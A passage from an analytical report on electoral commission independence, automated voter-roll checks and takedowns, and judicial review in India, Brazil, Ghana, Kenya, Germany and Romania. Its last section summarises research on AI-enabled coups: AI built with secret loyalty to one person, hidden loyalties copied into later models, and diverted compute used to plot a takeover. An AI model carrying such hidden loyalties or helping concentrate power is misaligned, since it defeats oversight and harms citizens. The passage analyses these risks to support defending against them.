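|---|---|---|
| Appointment | No party has a majority on the panel that chooses members | Members sometimes rule against the people who chose them |
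| Tenure | Members have fixed terms and are hard to remove | Members who annoy the government keep their posts |
| Budget | The law guarantees funding | The money arrives in full before the campaign |
| Staff | The body hires and dismisses its own staff | Local officials follow its orders, not the governor's |
| Legal powers | It can give binding orders | Police and ministries obey them |
| Access to data | It may inspect rolls, software and logs | Every member can see them and has help understanding them |

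An electoral body can be strong on one of these points and useless because of another. WFD's *Understanding and Assessing Electoral Commission Independence* (2022) presents Albania as a case of too much partisanship and Nepal as a case of too little authority. In Britain, the weak point is that ministers can issue a statement of priorities that the Electoral Commission has to take into account. Spotlight on Corruption's *Democracy in danger* (2025) recommends that parliament abolish this power, citing Viktor Orbán's transformation of Hungary's National Election Committee as a warning. Parties often object less to such powers once they are in office, and the paper accuses the Labour Party of a "volte face" on the issue.

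### Whether independence improves elections

*Building Better Electoral Management?*, a conference abstract, reports that regional studies have linked independent electoral bodies to better elections in Latin America and Africa, but global comparisons find a very weak or even negative relationship. It suggests that the studies may conflict because most had little detail on how each body was set up.

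*Who runs elections and how can they be improved?* (James, Loeber and colleagues, 2019) summarises the results of a larger research project that included work on this problem by Carolien van Ham and Holly Ann Garnett. Actual independence went with better elections, but formal design was only weakly related to actual independence, so a country that copies another's election law may not get elections of the same quality. The project also found that more money and better working conditions for election staff could improve how elections are run.

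A newer study, described in The Conversation's *The challenges African election bodies face go beyond democratic backsliding*, adds data on 48 African countries from 2012 to 2022. The researchers used one dataset on election quality and another on the autonomy of electoral bodies. They concluded that governments turning away from democracy are only one cause of the bodies' problems, and that the bodies also need more capacity and more cooperation from others.

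Both datasets rely heavily on expert judgement. An expert who thinks the ruling party stole an election will probably give the election a low score and also rate the commission as subservient. Some of the relationship between actual independence and good elections may therefore come from how researchers measure them. Formal independence doesn't have this problem, because anyone can check it in the law, and its relationship with good elections is weaker.

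A more basic difficulty with comparing countries is that they choose their own electoral bodies. Imagine 100 countries, 60 of which have strong courts and parties that accept defeat. Of those 60, 45 have independent commissions, compared with 15 of the other 40. Suppose 80% of the first group and 30% of the second hold fair elections, whatever kind of commission they have. Then about 68% of the countries with independent commissions will have fair elections, compared with 49% of the rest, even though the commissions make no difference. Garnett, Loeber and van Ham count the structure of a society among the causes of electoral malpractice, and anyone who compares countries without accounting for it will attribute its effects to the commissions.

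The bias can also make independent commissions look worse than they are. Countries with a history of rigged votes often create a commission because people don't trust the ministry, whereas Denmark's government runs its elections and few Danes seem to object. This might be why commissions look worse in the global comparisons than in the regional ones, since Latin America and Africa have few old democracies with trusted ministries.

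Researchers could partly avoid the problem by following the same country before and after a reform, ideally a reform forced by an outside event. Measuring a different outcome doesn't help much. Gaspard (2025), in *Politicians, Electoral Integrity, and Electoral Management Bodies*, studies satisfaction with democracy across countries, but people whose party won unfairly may be satisfied too. For now, the research gives some reason to want independence in practice, but little basis for predicting how much a better appointments law would help.

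### India's commission and its software

India has twice changed how it appoints election commissioners since the start of 2023. Before then, the government chose them alone. In March 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that a panel of the prime minister, the leader of the opposition and the chief justice should choose commissioners until parliament passed a law. Parliament passed one that December, replacing the chief justice with a cabinet minister (Mohanty, 2026, *SC delivers split verdict on plea seeking Constitution Bench reference*).

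The prime minister picks that minister, so the government has two of the three votes. Under the court's version, it would have needed the support of either the opposition leader or a judge. *Dr. Jaya Thakur vs Union Of India* (Datta, 2026), a Supreme Court opinion in a challenge to the law, quotes the rest of the procedure. A committee headed by the law minister draws up a list of five candidates, but the panel may consider people who aren't on it. A vacancy on the panel doesn't by itself make an appointment invalid, even if the empty seat is the opposition's. The law gives the opposition leader a seat that didn't exist before 2023, but no power to block an appointment. A five-judge bench was due to begin hearing the challenge on 8 December, according to LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Constitutes 5-Judge Constitution Bench To Hear Challenge To Election Commission* (2026).

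All three current commissioners took office under this law, but they have disagreed with each other, which suggests that the panel's makeup does not determine how commissioners behave. The Indian Express reported on 23 September 2026 that two of them, Sukhbir Singh Sandhu and Vivek Joshi, had objected at least 14 times in ten months to decisions that they said had gone ahead without their knowledge. They made four of these objections on one day, according to The New Indian Express' *Opposition closes ranks against CEC Gyanesh Kumar after report of dissent* (2026). The objections covered deletions from the voter rolls, changes to the registration form and access to voter data.

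In *Who controls your right to vote?*, Ashok Lavasa (2026), a former election commissioner, points out that the 2023 law requires the Commission to decide unanimously or, failing that, by majority. Lavasa therefore asks how orders that two of the three commissioners opposed could have been issued or stayed in force, and whether the full Commission ever considered them. Lavasa also thinks even a unanimous Commission would have lacked the power to make the change to the registration form, because amending the form requires government approval and has to go before parliament.

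The Commission rejects this account. At first it called the objections routine, according to The New Indian Express' *EC says reported internal objections were routine, rejects questions over its functioning* (2026). Three days later, all three commissioners met and said they had unanimously approved the original order for the roll revision and its later schedules. They added that the Supreme Court had upheld the order in May and that differing views were a normal part of their deliberations. *EC Announces Review Of ECINet Portal* (Bhatnagar, 2026) also reports their position that the court had upheld the form's added declaration for use in the revision.

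Both accounts could be true. Three commissioners can vote unanimously to revise a voter roll without voting on how closely two spellings of a surname have to match, or on whether an officer's screen has a button for approving a voter. In West Bengal, those choices did much to determine who lost their registration. A commission that votes only on the general order has therefore handed over much of its power to whoever manages the software.

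The Commission's later actions suggest it recognised a problem. It set up a committee that includes an outside expert from a technical institute to check whether ECINet, its central software platform, complies with the law. It also decided that new IT projects and changes to existing modules must go to a committee of officers and then to the full Commission. On 4 November it put the head of its IT division under another senior official, according to Hindustan Times' *More checks added on EC staff in eye of storm* (2026). On 28 July the Commission had also ordered that work be reallocated, but it recalled that order two days later and says it never carried it out. It then described the new arrangement to the Supreme Court in an affidavit (Hindustan Times' *New work order placed ECI’s IT dept under senior deputy commissioner’s oversight* (2026)).

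The Commission has been much less willing to let outsiders examine its software and records. In October it refused to disclose details of the ECINet software, and the Congress party accused it of hiding centralised manipulation of the rolls, according to Jagran's *ECINET विवाद* (2026). On 2 December it refused a retired naval officer's request for records of the 14 objections, citing an exemption for information that could endanger somebody's life or expose a confidential source, according to The New Indian Express's *Election Commission denies RTI request for records of 14 disagreements* (2026). It is hard to see how a commissioner's memo about a registration form could do either, and the Commission could have blacked out any names that needed protection.

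Opposition leaders have called for the chief election commissioner, Gyanesh Kumar, to leave office. In April, 73 members of parliament's upper house submitted a notice seeking his removal, which was still pending in September. One Congress leader accused him of acting on "His Master's orders". Nobody has published such an order, and the reported objections are about as consistent with a chief who bypassed colleagues to save time as with one who was serving the government.

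Kumar is hard to remove, because removing a chief election commissioner, like removing a Supreme Court judge, takes a two-thirds vote in both houses of Parliament. The government can remove the other two commissioners if the chief recommends it. Secure tenure is meant to protect commissioners from the government, but here it protects Kumar from the opposition. The two commissioners who objected to Kumar's actions partly depend on Kumar to keep their posts.

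### Brazil and Ghana

In Brazil, judges run national elections through the Superior Electoral Court, which also writes many of the detailed rules and decides disputes about them. Ghana's president appoints the members of its electoral commission, so on paper it is the most exposed of the three to influence from the incumbent.

| | India | Brazil | Ghana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses members | Prime minister, a minister and the opposition leader | Two high courts supply five of the seven; the president picks two lawyers from the Supreme Court's lists | The president, on the advice of a Council of State |
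| Term | Up to six years | Two years, renewable once | Until retirement |
| Removal | Chief: two-thirds of parliament. Others: if the chief recommends it | The Senate can remove Supreme Court justices | The president, if a judicial committee recommends it |
| Power over posts | Can order removal for breaching the campaign code | Can order removal within two hours | No general takedown power |
| Voter roll | Run by the Commission | Run by the court | Run by the commission |
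| Recent test | Disputed removals in West Bengal, 2026 | Incumbent lost by 1.8 points, 2022 | Governing party lost by about 15 points, 2024 |

In 2018 Ghana's president, Nana Akufo-Addo, removed the electoral commission's chair, whom the previous president had appointed, after a judicial committee found misconduct. He then appointed Jean Mensa as chair. The opposition National Democratic Congress distrusted the new leadership, and in September 2024 its supporters marched to demand an independent forensic audit of the voter register. The commission refused. In December the opposition's candidate, John Mahama, won the presidency easily, and Mensa's commission declared the result.

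A president's appointees can therefore announce that the president's party has lost. It is less certain how much they would resist pressure in a close race, because the governing party's candidate had conceded before the announcement and Mensa had no narrow result to defend. The 2020 election was closer, and Mensa declared Akufo-Addo the winner. The Supreme Court rejected Mahama's challenge.

On 20 October 2022, ten days before a close presidential runoff, Brazil's electoral court adopted a rule that gave platforms two hours to remove posts the court had found to be false, or one hour around election day. Platforms that missed the deadline faced fines of at least 100,000 reais an hour. Once the full court had ruled on a piece of disinformation, the court's president could extend the ruling to identical content elsewhere without starting a new case.

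Brazil's rule resembles India's automated removal rule in that one decision applies to every copy, but the two countries differ in who makes the first decision. In India, a police officer can send the notice, and that officer may answer to a minister who is campaigning. In Brazil, the incumbent, Jair Bolsonaro, had a large stake in the runoff, which he lost, but he did not control the takedown orders. The argument's first premise did not hold there because of how Brazil had divided these powers.

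In February 2024 the court added rules that ban deepfakes in campaigns, require labels on other AI-made material, and allow it to disqualify a candidate or remove a politician from office for using a deepfake. A ban this broad is easier to apply quickly than a test of whether each fake misled anyone, but it also covers obvious satire. To judge how evenly the court applies these rules, including in the October 2026 election, researchers would need a list of its orders showing which side each one hurt and whether other judges later upheld it.

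### When the referee has a stake

Bolsonaro's allies, and some Brazilian lawyers who don't like him, object that Brazil's Superior Electoral Court has itself become an enforcer with a stake in the outcome. The court writes the rules, enforces them and hears the appeals, so Edward Coke's 1610 complaint that the College of Physicians was both judge and party seems to apply. Alexandre de Moraes, the court's president during the 2022 election, was also leading Supreme Court investigations of Bolsonaro's supporters. In 2023 the electoral court barred Bolsonaro from running for office until 2030.

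This objection is partly about bias, which is different from having a stake. Judges don't stand for election, and disliking a candidate doesn't give them a stake in the outcome. But Brazil's Senate can remove Supreme Court justices, three of whom sit on the electoral court, and Bolsonaro's allies have campaigned for the removal of Moraes. Two-thirds of the Senate's seats were up for election in October 2026. Under the definition used here, a justice who might lose office if one side wins enough of those seats has a stake in the Senate races. The critics are right about this, though the stake is weaker than a candidate's because removal also requires a two-thirds vote.

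The court's defenders can argue that short terms make any one judge's influence temporary. Moraes left the electoral court in June 2024, whereas a governing party may control a ministry for decades. The court's members also owe their careers to several different presidents. Important rulings need a majority of the seven judges, and the losing side can appeal to the Supreme Court. The right to appeal is a weaker safeguard because three of the Supreme Court's 11 justices may be reviewing their own work.

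Defenders also argue that a false polling date does its damage within hours, so somebody has to be able to act quickly. This is a good argument for fast temporary orders, but it doesn't justify leaving an order in place after the vote or letting the same judges decide the appeal. A two-hour deadline, like India's three-hour one, also leaves the speaker little time to respond. Brazil could keep the speed and reduce the danger by publishing every order, ending each one automatically after the election unless a different panel renews it, and reserving the shortest deadline for lies about how to vote. Automatic expiry would have restored the Jharkhand Congress account, which X was still withholding six months after India's 2024 election.

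### Powers over automated enforcement

An electoral body with no stake in the outcome is still of little use if it can't find out what the software is doing. It needs to see the takedown orders, target lists, thresholds and logs, including those from systems that ministries, police forces and platforms run. The closest existing model is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires yearly independent audits of the largest platforms and lets the European Commission demand data and explanations of their algorithms. But the Commission is a general regulator, not an electoral body, and this power doesn't cover police cameras or voter rolls.

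India's recent trouble suggests that each member, not just the institution, should have the right to see this information. On paper, the Commission has complete access to its own software, but two of its three members reportedly complained that they learned about decisions only afterwards. The full Commission must now approve software changes, which should help. If this rule had applied in January, removing the approval button would have required the agreement of at least two commissioners.

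When an electoral body runs the system, somebody else should inspect it too. The ECINet review has one outside expert, but the Commission chose the committee and a Commission official leads it. Brazil's electoral court is more open about its voting-machine software. It lets political parties, universities and others inspect the source code for about a year before each election, and invites specialists to try to break into the machines. No similar public test exists for its takedown orders.

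Testing a voter-roll check before a campaign would take little time and few staff. If officials in West Bengal had first tried theirs on 2,000 randomly chosen voters, the software would have flagged about 340 of them, based on the rate later seen across the state. Ten officers could have visited all 340 in a week and would have found that roughly 270 were eligible even by the standards officials later used. The sample would probably also have shown that the rules flagged Muslims far more often than Hindus. The Commission could then have loosened the spelling and family-size rules before sending millions of notices.

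The remaining power is to pause a system during a campaign. In the United States, the National Voter Registration Act of 1993 imposes a version of this by requiring most states to finish any systematic removal of ineligible voters at least 90 days before a federal election. Officials can still remove people individually, for example after a death. The law reflects a sensible judgement that mistakes from a mass check in the last three months are unlikely to be corrected in time.

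A rule ending mass checks 90 days before an election would have stopped them in West Bengal on 23 January 2026, so the 2.72 million people whom officials removed after adjudication would have stayed on the roll for the April vote. The drawback is that some ineligible people could then have voted, but officials had already spent months looking for them and could have kept checking after the election.

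What happens to unresolved cases matters as much as the date. If a pause leaves flagged voters unable to vote, the errors stand for that election. In the hypothetical district, the challenger would have won by 2,000 votes instead of losing by 472 if all flagged voters had been allowed to vote until officials proved them ineligible.

Pausing takedown software is harder, because a complete halt would also leave fake polling dates and threats against poll workers online. The electoral body should be able to suspend one rule or one order at a time. For example, it could have told Meta to stop matching copies of content under whichever order had caught the wedding invitation to Rahul Gandhi, while leaving the scam filters on. A partisan body could abuse this power by suspending only the orders that hurt its side, so the electoral body should have to publish each suspension, with reasons, on the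 same day.

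## Judicial review

If an electoral body runs a harmful system itself or won't suspend one, people affected by the system can seek judicial review, in which a court examines official decisions and can set them aside. India's judges have dealt with both automated takedowns and software-flagged voters, so their record is a good test of the fifth premise, that safeguards either don't correct an incumbent's advantage or correct it too late.

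### What a judge can ask

Judges reviewing an official decision ask whether the law gave the official the power to make it, whether the official gave reasons, and whether the affected person had a chance to answer. They don't usually ask whether they would have made the same decision. In many countries, judges also consider whether the measure was proportionate. Supreme Court Observer's *Supreme Court backs Bihar SIR exercise* (2026) divides the proportionality test used by India's Supreme Court into four parts: a legitimate purpose, a rational connection between the measure and that purpose, no less restrictive alternative, and a fair balance with people's rights.

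These questions work well for a single decision. Police in Haryana, India, told Meta to block the Facebook page of a local outlet, Haryana 24 News Network. Mehta's *'Social Media Users Must Get Copies Of Content Blocking Orders'* reports that in October 2026 the Punjab and Haryana High Court set the notice aside because the officer who sent it lacked the required authority, and ordered Meta to restore the page within 24 hours. The court also held that authorities who send a platform a notice must inform the user. Bar and Bench's *Social media users must be given copy of takedown order* reports that the court read this duty into the IT Rules as part of natural justice, the principle that people should be able to answer a case against them.

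Automation makes each question harder to answer. Suppose copy-matching software had removed the outlet's videos because they resembled something on a banned list. No officer would have chosen them, so there would be no officer whose powers the judge could check. The police could say they never ordered the removal of those videos, and Meta could say it was following a police order. The only recorded reason for the removal might be a similarity score.

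Giving everyone a hearing also takes a long time. If each of the roughly 13.6 million voters flagged in West Bengal had received ten minutes, 1,000 officers working eight hours a day would have needed about 280 days. Proportionality is hard to judge from one case. An accountant who wrongly loses his registration can prove that error, but to show that a looser matching rule would have caught the same fake entries with fewer mistakes, he would need error rates, which the officials he is suing usually hold.

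### Three hours against 54 days

The Youth Congress filed its petition on 25 November 2026, and the next hearing is on 18 January, 54 days later. That wait is 432 times as long as the three hours platforms get to act on a takedown notice, and the January hearing may not produce a ruling.

The case could take longer still if the judges accept Meta's argument that users must first go to the company's grievance officer and then to an appeal committee. Meta's lawyer said seven or eight judgments supported this. The Youth Congress replied that the complaints system has a route for urgent cases, but that its own case fits none of the categories on the form, according to Jha's *Meta opposes Youth Congress petition in Delhi HC*. Requiring people to complain first is usually sensible because it keeps thousands of small disputes out of court. Shortly before an election, however, the complaints process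 can take up the whole campaign, so judges should be more willing to waive the requirement then.

Most takedowns never reach a judge because the platform complies. X has fought the Indian government harder than most companies, but it said it complied with 26,641 of the 29,118 removal requests (91%) it received in the first half of 2025 (South First, *Karnataka HC seeks Union government's response on X Corp's petition*, 2026).

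### From Shreya Singhal to Sahyog

The main precedent on takedowns is *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015). The Supreme Court struck down a law against "grossly offensive" online messages because it was too vague, but upheld Section 69A because of its safeguards. It also narrowed Section 79(3)(b), so that a platform would lose safe harbour only if it ignored a court order or an official notification about content that the constitution allows the state to restrict.

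Judges have since shown that they can act before an election. A 2023 rule allowed a government fact-check unit to identify false or misleading content about the central government's business, and platforms that left such content up risked losing their safe harbour. The government formally set up the unit on 20 March 2024, a month before voting began in the general election. The Supreme Court suspended it the next day. In September the Bombay High Court struck down the rule, after a third judge broke a tie between two others. The judges in the majority objected, among other things, that the government would be deciding what was true about itself.

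The Karnataka High Court was far more favourable to the government in September 2025, when it rejected X's challenge to Sahyog, the website through which officials send takedown notices. Justice M. Nagaprasanna wrote that social media could not be left in "anarchic freedom", as quoted in Verdictum's *No Social Media Platform Can Treat Indian Marketplace As A Mere Playground*. X had argued that Section 79(3)(b) only describes when a platform loses immunity and gives officials no power to block anything, so they must use Section 69A and its safeguards. This is a strong argument, because officials have little reason to follow those safeguards if an easier procedure achieves the same result. The best reply is that a Section 79 notice doesn't compel removal, since the platform can leave the post up and defend it in court, although few companies will take that risk for a user's post.

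The court also held that X, as an American company, couldn't claim the right to free speech, which the constitution gives only to citizens. JURIST's *India dispatch* (2025) calls the reasoning weak because the right to equal treatment does cover foreign companies. The Leaflet's *An exhaustive takedown of Karnataka HC’s decision upholding Sahyog portal* criticizes the 351-page ruling for "paying lip service" to the constitution's limits on restricting speech. As a result of the ruling, users who have the right to free speech often never see the order, and the company that does see it can't invoke that right. The Haryana ruling would close much of this gap if other courts followed it.

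X appealed, and on 10 March 2026 two judges of the Karnataka court asked the government to respond. On 22 July the Supreme Court paused that appeal and three other challenges, including one by the comedian Kunal Kamra, because the government wanted to transfer them to the Supreme Court (Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*). The Bombay High Court then adjourned its two cases indefinitely, according to Free Press Journal's *Bombay HC Adjourns Kunal Kamra’s Plea Against Sahyog Portal Sine Die*. A single ruling could prevent contradictory decisions in different states. But the order did not stop the portal, and in August X was asking the Gujarat High Court to change a direction that it join Sahyog (LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction*, 2026).

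### The voter rolls before the Supreme Court

Bihar was the first state to go through the Special Intensive Revision. The Supreme Court never suspended the revision there, but it changed how the Election Commission carried it out. On 14 August 2025 it ordered the Commission to publish the names of about 6.5 million people missing from the draft roll and the reasons they were left off. In September it made the Commission accept Aadhaar, India's national identity card, as proof of identity. The final roll had 2.15 million names that weren't in the draft, according to the Supreme Court of India's *Association For Democratic Reforms Vs. Election Commission of India* (2026). Some of these were probably first-time voters, so the Court's orders don't explain all the additions. Bihar voted in November 2025, six months before the Court decided whether the revision was lawful.

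The Supreme Court of India issued its first major order on West Bengal on 19 January 2026, in *Mostari Banu versus The Election Commission of India* (2026). It told officials to display the names of flagged voters in village and ward offices, gave people ten more days after that to submit documents, and let them send a representative to their hearing. The order lists several of the rules used to flag voters, such as the limit of six children, but doesn't decide whether they were lawful.

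By 20 February work had stalled, and the Commission and the state government were arguing over whether the state had supplied officers of high enough rank. With both sides' agreement, the Court asked the chief justice of the Calcutta High Court to lend serving and retired judges to decide the remaining cases, and scheduled a week to ten days for the work. It also declared that their orders would count as orders of the Court (*Mostari Banu versus The Election Commission of India*). This made local officials obey, but it also meant that voters who questioned a removal were disputing a decision made in the Supreme Court's name.

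The difficulty became obvious at a hearing on 13 April, ten days before voting began. The Commission's lawyer said the judicial officers had rejected 47% of cases. When another lawyer complained that the officers hadn't recorded reasons, Chief Justice Surya Kant replied, "We cannot doubt the judicial officers" (Roy, 2026, *Can't Interfere with Poll Results*). His colleague Joymalya Bagchi was more candid about errors, saying that 70% accuracy would be excellent for someone checking 1,000 documents a day.

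Reviewing a thousand documents in an eight-hour day leaves 29 seconds for each. If 30% of the roughly six million decisions were wrong, about 1.8 million voters would have been wrongly kept or removed. Bagchi used his figure as an illustration, not a measurement, to explain why voters needed a robust appeal process. But the appeal tribunals had started hearing cases only that day, and the Court refused to set them a deadline.

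Later in April the Court declined to let people vote while their appeals were pending. It did order the Commission to add to the rolls anyone who won an appeal before the cut-off date, but as described earlier, hardly anyone won in time. By September 19 four tribunal judges had resigned, and the tribunals had decided about 100,000 appeals and had more than 3.7 million left (Supreme Court Observer's *Challenge to the ECI’s Special Intensive Revision of Electoral Rolls*), which would take around 15 years at that rate.

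At the April hearing Bagchi also discussed what the Court might do after the vote. He said it would not interfere if 10% of voters couldn't vote but the winner's margin was above 10%. If the margin was below 5%, he said, "we have to apply our mind". Comparing removals with margins is a reasonable first filter, because removing fewer people than the margin can't have changed who won a seat. By the counts described earlier, 26 of the BJP's seats would pass this filter if only the adjudicated removals are counted.

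However, the remark is not binding, and Indian law makes such a challenge hard to win. A petition against a result must be filed within 45 days. The challenger normally has to show that the violation materially affected the result, which is difficult when nobody knows how the people missing from the voter roll would have voted. Courts have also generally refused to reopen the roll in these cases.

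### What the May judgment decided and left open

The Supreme Court of India (2026) upheld the Bihar revision on 27 May 2026, four weeks after West Bengal finished voting. It held that the law allows the Commission to order a special revision, and that this one was proportionate. Being on the roll creates a presumption that a voter is eligible, but the Commission can test it. The Court also accepted the Commission's choice of documents, and found that voters' rights to notice and a hearing had survived "in substance".

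The Commission may also look into citizenship, but only to decide who belongs on the roll. Removing someone on this ground doesn't make them a foreigner. The Commission must refer the case for a decision to the central government, which has a stake in future elections. The Court wrote in its reasoning that the decision must come before the next election, but in its formal directions it wrote only "preferably". People wrongly recorded as dead, absent or moved may seek judicial review, though most would have to find a lawyer.

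Bar and Bench's *Yes SIR, no voters*, a critique by the law student Adarsh Anand, argues that the Court should have examined who lost their registration. By Anand's figures, Muslims made up 24.7% of the voters initially flagged in Bihar but 32% of the 323,000 removed after checks on the ground. The Court could have asked the Commission to explain this gap, which is the kind of evidence a proportionality test requires. The gap could have an innocent cause, such as differences in which documents people own.

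The judgment didn't decide whether the software's "logical discrepancy" flags were lawful. The Commission hadn't used that category in Bihar at first. On 28 October, the Commission's lawyer argued that the Court had already examined every step of the revision, and Bagchi corrected him. The Court had allowed the flags in West Bengal only as an interim arrangement and had never ruled on their legality, Roy reports in *We are yet to decide on validity of logical discrepancy in SIR*. By 28 October, West Bengal had voted and changed its government, and the 45 days for challenging the result had run out.

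In *Logical discrepancy but illogical interim orders?*, Krishnan asks what would happen if the Court now struck down the category. The Court could restore people's names for future elections, but it has no obvious way to give them back the vote they lost in April.

Voters in Delhi may fare better, because the city's next assembly election isn't due until 2030. The software flagged over 3.3 million people there, and in September the judges asked whether notices told voters how to resolve the problem (Hindustan Times, *‘Notices going almost mechanically’*, 2026). They also suggested that the Commission publish answers to common questions (Roy, *Delhi SIR*). In October they gave the Commission two weeks to deal with roughly 4.3 million voters missing from the draft roll (Aishwarya Lakshmi T, *SC tells EC to find the 43 lakh missing Delhi voters*).

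### Tools from Kenya, Germany and Romania

Kenya's constitution gives its Supreme Court 14 days to decide a challenge to a presidential election. In August 2017 the electoral commission declared that President Uhuru Kenyatta had beaten Raila Odinga by about nine points. Odinga alleged that someone had tampered with the electronic transmission of results, and the Court ordered the commission to give experts supervised access to its servers and logs. The commission only partly complied, so the judges inferred that hackers or officials had interfered with the system, or that officials had bungled the transmission and wouldn't admit it. They annulled the election 24 days after the vote.

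The majority relied on how officials had run the election, not on proof that Odinga had won. Under Bagchi's suggested test, a nine-point win would probably have been upheld. Two judges dissented, and one of them found that the original paper forms supported the declared result. A court that infers the worst from a refusal can punish voters for an official's incompetence. But without some penalty for refusing, a commission with something to hide would do best to keep its servers closed. An Indian court could draw the same inference if the Election Commission refused an order to disclose its matching rules.

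Germany's Federal Constitutional Court set a standard for voting software in 2009, when it ruled on the computers that about two million Germans had used in the 2005 federal election. The court held that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting reliably and without special expertise, which these machines didn't allow. It left the 2005 result in place because nobody had shown that the machines made mistakes.

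The German standard covers voting and counting, but it would also be useful for voter rolls. It would allow a published rule that flags anyone who shares an ancestor with more than six voters, because a schoolteacher could check it, but not a secret rule about how closely two spellings must match. The standard suits takedown systems less well because most people can't follow how a classifier scores a post, though they could still check an order if they received a copy.

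Romania's Constitutional Court went furthest when it annulled the whole presidential election on 6 December 2024, two days before the runoff and with voting abroad already under way. Călin Georgescu, a little-known far-right candidate, had won the first round in November, and the court had confirmed that result four days before the annulment. It relied on declassified intelligence documents that described undeclared spending and a coordinated campaign for him on TikTok.

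Elena Lasconi, who was due to face Georgescu in the runoff, condemned the decision. The Venice Commission, a Council of Europe body that advises on constitutional law, warned that courts shouldn't annul elections based on classified intelligence alone, and that the effect of online campaigning on voters is hard to prove. The investigative outlet Snoop later reported that the National Liberals, a governing party, had paid for one of the TikTok campaigns. The annulment also gave the governing parties another chance after both their candidates had missed the runoff. The Romanian judges may have been right that the campaign broke the law, but they had much less evidence than such a drastic remedy requires.

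### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | Example | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish lists | Bihar, 2025 | People can object before the vote | Voters still have to do the work |
| Restore a person or post | Haryana news page, 2026 | Corrects a proven error | Too slow for millions of cases |
| Suspend a system | Fact-check unit, 2024 | Prevents errors before they happen | Also stops legitimate enforcement |
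| Rerun the election | Kenya, 2017 | Can replace an unreliable result | Costly, and may not be fairer |

Suspension is usually the best remedy for a mass system close to an election, if something workable can take its place. The fact-check unit was new, so suspending it left things as they were. West Bengal also had a fallback in the previous year's roll. Mamata Banerjee, then the chief minister, asked the Court to let the state vote on that roll, and the law on special revisions keeps the old roll in force until the new one is complete. The old roll listed many dead people, but such an entry does harm only if somebody votes in that name, and polling officials can check for that.

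If judges won't suspend a system, they could let disputed voters cast provisional ballots, which officials set aside. American states use these for people who say they are registered but aren't on the voter list. In West Bengal, officials would have needed to examine the ballots only in seats where there were enough to change the winner, at most a small fraction of the state's 294. India has no such ballot for people missing from the roll, so this would probably need a new law or an exceptional court order.

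Rerunning an election should be a last resort. Odinga boycotted Kenya's rerun, saying the electoral commission hadn't fixed its problems, and Kenyatta won 98% of the vote on a turnout of about 39%. In Romania, election officials barred Georgescu from the rerun, and the outgoing president stayed in office beyond the end of his term.

### When judges are the problem

All of these remedies assume that judges are independent. Russia's Supreme Court took Yabloko off the ballot, and Thailand's Constitutional Court dissolved the party that had won the most seats in the previous election. An incumbent who controls the courts can use judicial review to remove challengers, and the removal then has a stronger claim to legality than if a ministry had ordered it. Honest judges can also be intimidated. After the Kenyan ruling, Kenyatta called the judges crooks. The evening before the court was due to hear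 a petition to postpone the rerun, gunmen shot the deputy chief justice's driver. Only two of the seven judges came to the hearing, too few to proceed.

Even independent judges can decide who wins an election. In 2000, five of the nine justices of the US Supreme Court stopped a recount in Florida with George W. Bush 537 votes ahead. Refusing to act also carries this risk, because leaving a disputed system running can decide a close election. The Indian Supreme Court affected who could choose West Bengal's government when it declined to let people with pending appeals vote.

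A captured court can do little to help an incumbent if it can only order officials to publish lists, explain decisions or let disputed voters cast provisional ballots, but it can do a lot if it can disqualify candidates or cancel results. Countries can therefore make the more limited orders easy to get at short notice, and require more judges, public evidence and a strict deadline for disqualifying candidates or cancelling results.

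## From election enforcement to concentrated power through advanced AI

An incumbent's orders, like a court's, matter only if people carry them out. Police have to make the arrests, clerks update the voter roll, and companies remove the posts. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could end this dependence on people. They use "advanced AI" to mean systems that surpass top human experts in fields that matter for gaining or holding power, such as weapons design, political strategy and hacking.

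### The argument

Even a dictator can't collect taxes or guard the borders alone, so soldiers, civil servants and workers all hold some power, including the power to refuse to cooperate.

Second, AI could do these people's jobs. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a leading company could run millions or even billions of AI workers around the clock, if each needed only as much computation as a human brain. Soldiers and police also do physical work, so replacing them would take robots. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. The office work looks much closer to automation now than it did in April 2025.

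The third step concerns whom the AI systems serve, because replacing people won't concentrate power if the new systems obey the law as faithfully as the old staff did. A leader could openly demand AI that puts the leader's orders first, which Forethought calls singular loyalty. A president who commands the armed forces could ask for robots that follow presidential orders, and the builders might never decide what the robots should do when an order is illegal. Davidson says in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that programming robots to follow the president might be completely legal under current American law.

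Someone could also build AI that appears to serve everyone but secretly works for one person. Forethought thinks the person most likely to do this is the head of an AI company who has already replaced its researchers with obedient AI. That person could have the AI researchers hide the same loyalty in every later model, including those that armies buy.

Finally, a few people could keep the strongest AI systems to themselves. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson estimated that an executive who secretly diverted 1% of a company's computing power could have the equivalent of a million capable people plotting a takeover.

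### Three routes to power

The most familiar route to concentrated power is a military coup. More than 200 succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but coups are rare in mature democracies, where soldiers expect each other to defend the constitution. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which explains that a coup succeeds when soldiers come to believe everyone else is going along with it. A plotter therefore doesn't need most of the army. Davidson told AXRP that 10% of an automated force could be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

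A plotter could instead build a new force. Today this takes many people and a long time, so the authorities would probably find out. A company with automated factories and general-purpose robots might do it quickly, without any employees who could warn the police.

In backsliding, an elected leader gradually removes the checks on their power, often with real popular support. Davidson's clearest example is Venezuela under Hugo Chávez. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a paper on AI and civilian control, cites research showing that democracies now erode this way more often than through classic coups.

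Backsliding is the closest of these to election enforcement because it uses many of the same tools. Forethought points out that governments have legal powers they rarely use because they lack staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could enforce minor laws against every opponent while leaving supporters alone. Forethought also warns that loyal AI would be especially dangerous in bodies meant to check the leader, such as electoral commissions. In West Bengal, officers stayed in their posts but could no longer clear voters after the approval button disappeared from their screens. Nobody has shown that the Election Commission did this for partisan reasons, but a commission that served the government could do the same.

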